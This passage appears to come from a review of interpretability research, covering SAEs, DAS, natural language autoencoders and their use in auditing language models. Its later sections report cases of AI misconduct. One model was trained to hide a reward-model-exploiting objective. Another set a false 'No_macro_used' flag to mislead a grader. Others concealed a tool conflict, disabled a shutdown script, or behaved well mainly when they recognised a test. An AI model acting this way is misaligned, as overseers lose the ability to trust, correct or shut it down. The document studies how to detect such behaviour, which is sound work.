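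Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. For example, they tagged a latent "baseball" if it fired often in posts with that tag and seldom in others. After filtering, they kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. On several sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored about as well as AxBench had reported for LoRA, but below prompting.

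This shows that some SAE latents steer well when their labels are good. It doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA on the same concepts, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and tested the SAE latents on a different, heavily filtered set of concepts. Their concepts may have been easier, since prompting also scored better on them than on AxBench's. Choosing a separate steering strength for each latent probably isn't why the latents did well, because AxBench also chose a strength for each concept, according to its paper. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that it helped because they understood AxBench to have used one strength for all latents.

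Jørgensen and Hansen's filter included a score for how much each latent affects the output, but leaving that score out made only a modest difference. Labels based just on when a latent fires were enough to predict its effect on the output. In tests by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons mostly failed to predict the neurons' effects. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but one likely reason is that comparing a unit's firing with thousands of labelled posts gives a much better label than reading a handful of excerpts.

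### Learning a direction from interventions

Distributed alignment search (DAS) makes the intervention itself the training signal. Makelov and colleagues' disputed direction in GPT-2 came from this method. It takes a base prompt with activations b and a source prompt with activations s, and replaces b with

b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

The rows of R are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, so this formula extends the earlier one from patching along one direction to patching along several. Training leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts R until the patched model gives the answer the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

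Suppose the hypothesis is that Llama identifies the state before it retrieves the capital. The answer to the base prompt is the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the answer to the source prompt is the nickname of the state containing Oakland. If R picks out only the state, the patched model should output "Sacramento", which is the answer to neither prompt. The source prompt's answer should not also be a capital, because a direction that carried the finished answer "Sacramento" would then pass as well.

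DAS therefore needs a hypothesis from the start, because the hypothesis supplies the target answers for training. It can't reveal an intermediate step that nobody has proposed. If the search fails, the hypothesis may be wrong, or the researcher may have looked in the wrong layer or used too few directions. A successful search needs checking on new examples, since DAS has found directions that work even in a layer with random weights.

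*RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without disturbing the others. The causal editing test with Paris and Tokyo was a test of this kind. *RAVEL* compared five families of methods on Llama 2 7B, and a version of DAS trained on several objectives at once performed best.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark that covers the indirect object task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. One half compares ways of finding circuits. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and averages over the resulting curve to avoid rewarding a lucky choice of size. When Arora and colleagues ran RelP on this half using Llama 3.1, its average distance from perfect faithfulness was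 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. The simplest gradient estimate also got 0.08, so RelP's advantage seems to matter more for single neurons than for the attention heads and whole MLP layers that MIB uses.

The other half of MIB compares methods for finding a variable, such as which answer option is correct, in the model's activations. A method passes if changing the variable it found has the predicted effect on the output. DAS did best, and SAE latents did no better than "neurons". The "neurons" here are individual coordinates of the model's hidden vectors, which mostly lack the privileged status of MLP neurons. This makes the result worse for SAEs, because their latents should easily beat nearly arbitrary axes.

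DAS's win over SAEs is less surprising, because researchers train DAS on interventions for the same task they test it on, whereas they train SAEs to reconstruct general text without labels. The benchmark shows how much a labelled hypothesis helps when one is available, but not how well either method would do without one.

In a competition based on MIB, entries that used nonlinear functions improved substantially on this second half, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). This might mean that some variables aren't encoded linearly. But a more flexible method has more ways to produce the desired output without finding anything the model uses, so its results need stricter controls.

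### Finding concepts nobody named in advance

Unlike probes, difference in means and DAS, SAEs don't need someone to say what to look for. The cases in favour of SAEs mostly come from this difference.

SAE latents can help find faults in a dataset. The harmful and harmless requests that Smith and colleagues collected differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and a probe could have relied on this. The latents that the SAE probe selected made the difference obvious, and the team removed it. Removing it probably also helped the linear probes that later beat the SAE, because they could no longer learn to rely on formatting.

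Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they noticed that one latent often fired on ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the dataset's label for 25% of them. On those sentences, a classifier based on this latent did much better than logistic regression, although the two were about equally accurate overall. Logistic regression probably did worse because it had learned some of the labelling mistakes, while the SAE was trained without the labels.

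Even so, the SAE wasn't essential to these discoveries. Logistic regression also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the ChatGPT classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, the classifier responded most to punctuation, which would have exposed the other fault. The SAE still helps because it separates several patterns that a single probe would blend into one direction, and because public tools already provide examples and descriptions for many latents.

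SAEs have also beaten baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in programming) when there were few labelled examples. Smith and colleagues regard this as a somewhat niche case, because the concept is simple enough for an SAE to learn easily.

These strengths and weaknesses suggest using the methods in sequence. Researchers can use an SAE to find a concept that nobody had thought of. They can then name the concept, collect labelled examples of it and train a probe, which will usually be the better detector.

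### Changing the model, or decomposing its weights

Two newer approaches don't break activations into features. One is to train a model that is easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and others at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a circuit has far fewer connections to trace than the 100,000 in the agreement example. The main limitation is that this produces a new model and doesn't explain the neurons in existing dense models such as Llama or Pythia.

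The other approach, parameter decomposition, divides up the weights of an existing model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues for it by distinguishing features of the activations, which are patterns in the recorded numbers, from features of the model, which the model's later computations use. A method that looks at only one layer's activations may find the first kind and miss the second.

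Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", with two latents active per object, or it could learn one latent per combination, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations. Those latents would have accurate labels and reconstruct the activations perfectly, but they would be the wrong units for explaining what the later layers do.

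In another of Apollo's examples, ten ReLU neurons receive a number x, and the next layer adds up their outputs with fixed weights to approximate x². Each neuron might start firing when x passes a particular value, so a label like "x is above 3" could be perfectly accurate for one of them. But the next layer uses only the weighted sum that approximates x², which is one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space. Nothing in the activations distinguishes that direction from the others, though it is easy to find from the next layer's weights. Finding it would be much harder in a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions at once, with each neuron taking part in about 20 of them.

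One commenter on Apollo's post replied that researchers can often identify patterns the model doesn't use by intervening on them or by repeating the analysis on a model with random weights. This works for patterns that have no effect on the output, but it may not help with the coloured shapes, because swapping the "blue square" latent for the "red square" one would change the output as expected.

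Apollo proposes splitting the weights into parts and looking for the split that makes those parts as simple as possible. In the squaring example, one part could contain the weights into and out of all ten neurons, and its label would be "squares x". This label would describe an operation, which you couldn't get from a list of the inputs that make each neuron fire.

Transcoders also use information from beyond a single set of activations, but Apollo doubts that the standard versions of any published method handle all of its examples. Apollo's own approach is difficult in practice because of the number of weights. One MLP layer in Pythia 2.8B has about 10,000 activations per token but over 50 million weights. In the comments on the post, a researcher on the project described related training experiments as painful and very sensitive to their settings.

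## How these explanations have fared in audits of real models

Before releasing a model, a company may audit it for misbehaviour that ordinary tests could miss. An auditor who relies on readings of the model's activations usually has no known answer to check them against. Researchers have therefore practised on models with a deliberately planted fault, so that their findings could be checked. Anthropic has also used readings of activations on its Claude models before release.

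### A planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had researchers who didn't know the objective try to find it. Anthropic later repeated the exercise with AI agents as the auditors and a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target. The target's training text included fake documents about a nonexistent Oxford University study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The study supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An auditor may soon notice the preference for chocolate, but wins only by discovering that the model's odd behaviours exploit known errors in reward models.

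SAEs have helped with this task, but how much is unclear. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text that left those documents out. The first SAE may have served mainly as a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents.

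An ordinary search can do that too. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let agents search the target's pretraining text, the agents often typed something like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, because they expected the fault to come from that data and spent most of their time on it. In a real audit, text that reveals the fault may be extremely rare or absent, so it is more useful to ask whether an auditor can read the objective from the model's activations alone.

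### Turning activations into text

SAE latents need labels, and an idea without its own latent is easy to miss. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description of an activation directly. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one residual-stream vector in place of a token in its prompt and writes up to about 500 tokens of text. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to reproduce the vector. Their score is the share of variance explained:

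1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. If the text carried no information, the reconstructor could do no better than guess the average, which scores 0. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to better reconstructions become more likely.

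This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads passages and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one ends. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. But the verbalizer then learns from another model's guesses how to describe activations, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

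They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### The audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained an NLA and a new SAE on general text without the Oxford documents, and gave them to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with the NLA but without access to the training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without the NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

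The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but agents found none for the idea that connects them. The NLA's descriptions sometimes identified a behaviour as a known bias of reward models, and a few mentioned the Oxford study. The descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. They mainly helped agents link a behaviour they had already noticed to its cause.

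The researchers placed both tools at a layer where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never the idea connecting them. A real auditor, who wouldn't know the answer in advance, would have had a harder time because they would have had no such guide to the right layer.

The grading may also have slightly favored the NLA. A language model graded the agents' reports, and the researchers added a clause to its instructions telling it to credit evidence from the audited model's internals, because they had found that the older instructions led it to undervalue such evidence. They finalized the new instructions before grading all the runs.

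### Where a statement comes from

When an NLA's description mentions the Oxford study, that information could come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, which had already been trained on the invented documents. The result at the later layer is some evidence that the activation matters, since a verbalizer drawing only on its weights should have mentioned reward models there too.

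*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines this problem in other systems that describe activations. The describing model got strong results on a common test, which asks for facts about the input, without any access to the target model's activations. In controlled tests where the two models knew different things, the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge instead of the target's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on their accuracy tests, which they use only to compare NLAs with each other.

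Starting the verbalizer as a copy of the target reduces the mismatch in knowledge, but it also makes the error harder to detect, because any inference the verbalizer adds will probably sound like something the target could have represented. This is the researchers' most serious worry about the method. A linear probe or an SAE has much less capacity to add information of its own.

Some errors are easy to catch, because anyone can compare the description with the text the model was reading. On a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to check many such claims and found several patterns:

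- Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations.
- Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this was too noisy to settle individual cases.
- The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although the reconstructions improved.

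These patterns give auditors reasonable rules of thumb for judging claims about the input. They may not apply to claims about what the model is planning or whether it suspects a test, which nobody can check against the text. Repetition is especially weak evidence for these claims, since a verbalizer biased towards a particular claim could produce it at every token.

Direct questions make the problem worse. The researchers also trained activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation. Simply rewording the questions shifted the oracles' scores by about 10%, and a question such as "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" gives the oracle a plausible answer to repeat. A description that mentions Russian without being asked about languages is better evidence than an answer to a question about them.

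### What auditors checked in released models

In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests, so the company couldn't tell whether it would behave as well in real use. Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition while the model ran, and misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports this case and adds that SAEs did no better than the simple direction.

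The intervention shows that the 0% score depended on something the direction encodes. It doesn't show that the direction encodes only the model's recognition that it is being tested. The 8% also isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use.

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs helped explain why early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the message mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the auditors replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and rarely any other.

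This pattern led the auditors to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples, which were independent evidence for the hypothesis, so it would have been useful even if individual descriptions were wrong about what the model represented.

In another case, the auditors rigged a tool for running code to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. Words about deception appeared in them only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the finding that the model had worked out the answer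 beforehand, since features for "ends in 91" were active before the tool ran and influenced the answer more than those for 92. The graph estimates causal influence from gradients and doesn't test the conclusion about deception.

The most worrying interpretation had the least support. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then added a variable named "No_macro_used" and set it to true. In the NLA's descriptions, the variable was a way to mislead a grader. Anthropic says this reveals that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. The false variable is suspicious by itself, but the explanation of why the model added it rests only on observation.

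Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a related idea by intervention in Opus 4.6. They asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. To change this, they edited a description so that it called even numbers penalised instead of rewarded. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference Δ between the two outputs to steer the model:

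h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word in the edited text. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model. As with other kinds of steering, a direction that changes the output need not be the one the model normally uses.

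### Does the model recognise a test?

The most systematic trial of NLAs so far has been on unspoken evaluation awareness, where a model represents that it is being tested but doesn't write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test.

If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, this rule would mistakenly flag about 5% of responses. Flag rates in evaluations therefore need to be compared with those in ordinary use. The researchers flagged 2 of 50 internal coding conversations, both about designing evaluations, and under 1% of ordinary conversations with users. They flagged 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding and 26% in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In 7 of the 16 evaluations they examined, the NLA rate was above 5%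 although the model never mentioned a test.

They then tried to change the model's awareness of being tested. Adding a direction for "this is a test" raised the NLA rate in all six evaluations they used, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged in eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

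These results make it unlikely that the descriptions mention tests at random, but the verbalizer may still be inferring the test from other cues. Suppose an activation represents only "a bug report about Django", a web framework that appears often in SWE-bench. A verbalizer that has learned to associate Django with SWE-bench could add the benchmark's name to its description. Rewriting the question would remove the cue and lower the NLA rate, even if the model's activations had never represented the benchmark. Steering is better evidence that the verbalizer can read the relevant direction, but it doesn't show that the direction was active before anyone added it.

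The method also misses cases. In a test that gives Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected suspicion of a test less often than Claude expressed it in writing. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even tokens next to the written suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it. The researchers therefore recommend using the rates to compare evaluations or conditions, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

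### Judging tools by their usefulness

By the end of 2026, two of the groups that had done most to develop SAEs had stopped making a complete explanation of neural networks their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change in December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues argue that researchers should choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and use the simplest method that works. They regret spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction in SAEs. Nobody knew how to infer what SAEs could do from a smaller but nonzero reconstruction error, whereas researchers soon got an answer by testing SAEs on practical tasks.

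One of their own investigations needed no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through maths problems in a simulated terminal, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The team read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. An explanation in terms of neurons or latents would have taken much more work and might have added little.

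Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its written reasoning, as the DeepMind team did with Gemini, may reveal less. Lindsey argues that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Another reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems, and investigators need to know what led to those actions.

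NLAs are of limited use for such monitoring because they write hundreds of tokens about every activation, which makes a full reading impractical for conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens. The Jacobian lens requires less compute. It uses averaged gradients to read out the concepts a model represents at each layer. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results from an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The improved lens is still a single linear map per layer, so it can't draw inferences as a verbalizer can.

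A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely start with a plan for how they will be useful. The team accepts that this might be true and wants some researchers to keep doing open-ended work. It also warns that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

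Joshi and colleagues think this danger goes deeper than choosing a bad benchmark. They argue that success on a proxy is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Their example is SAE probes that worked on their training distribution but failed on new text. The training data hadn't determined which features would generalise, so good scores couldn't show that the probes had found the right ones.

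The hidden-objective audit is open to the same objection. The target was trained on documents that described its objective in words, so an NLA could find the phrase "reward model bias". A model that learned a bad objective only from rewards might have no such phrase. An NLA that depends on the wording would succeed in this audit but fail on that model, and no published audit has yet shown whether NLAs depend on it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues call the hidden-objective audit a good proxy for understanding a model, but they hold projects on deliberately constructed models to a higher standard because such models may have quirks that don't generalise.

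The audits of released models avoid this artificiality, but nobody knows in advance what there is to find. They can show that a reading led to a useful discovery, as with the mistranslated training examples, but not how many problems the tools missed or how often a plausible reading with no independent check was wrong.

An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an auditor puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10%, and the tool detects one in 15% of runs on models that have one, with no false alarms. After one run that finds nothing, the chance is 8.6%. Ten such runs would lower it to about 2%, but only if each run had an independent chance of success. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words, such as the trigger for an implanted backdoor. If the same were true of the objective, every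 run would miss it for the same reason, so repeating the audit would add no assurance.
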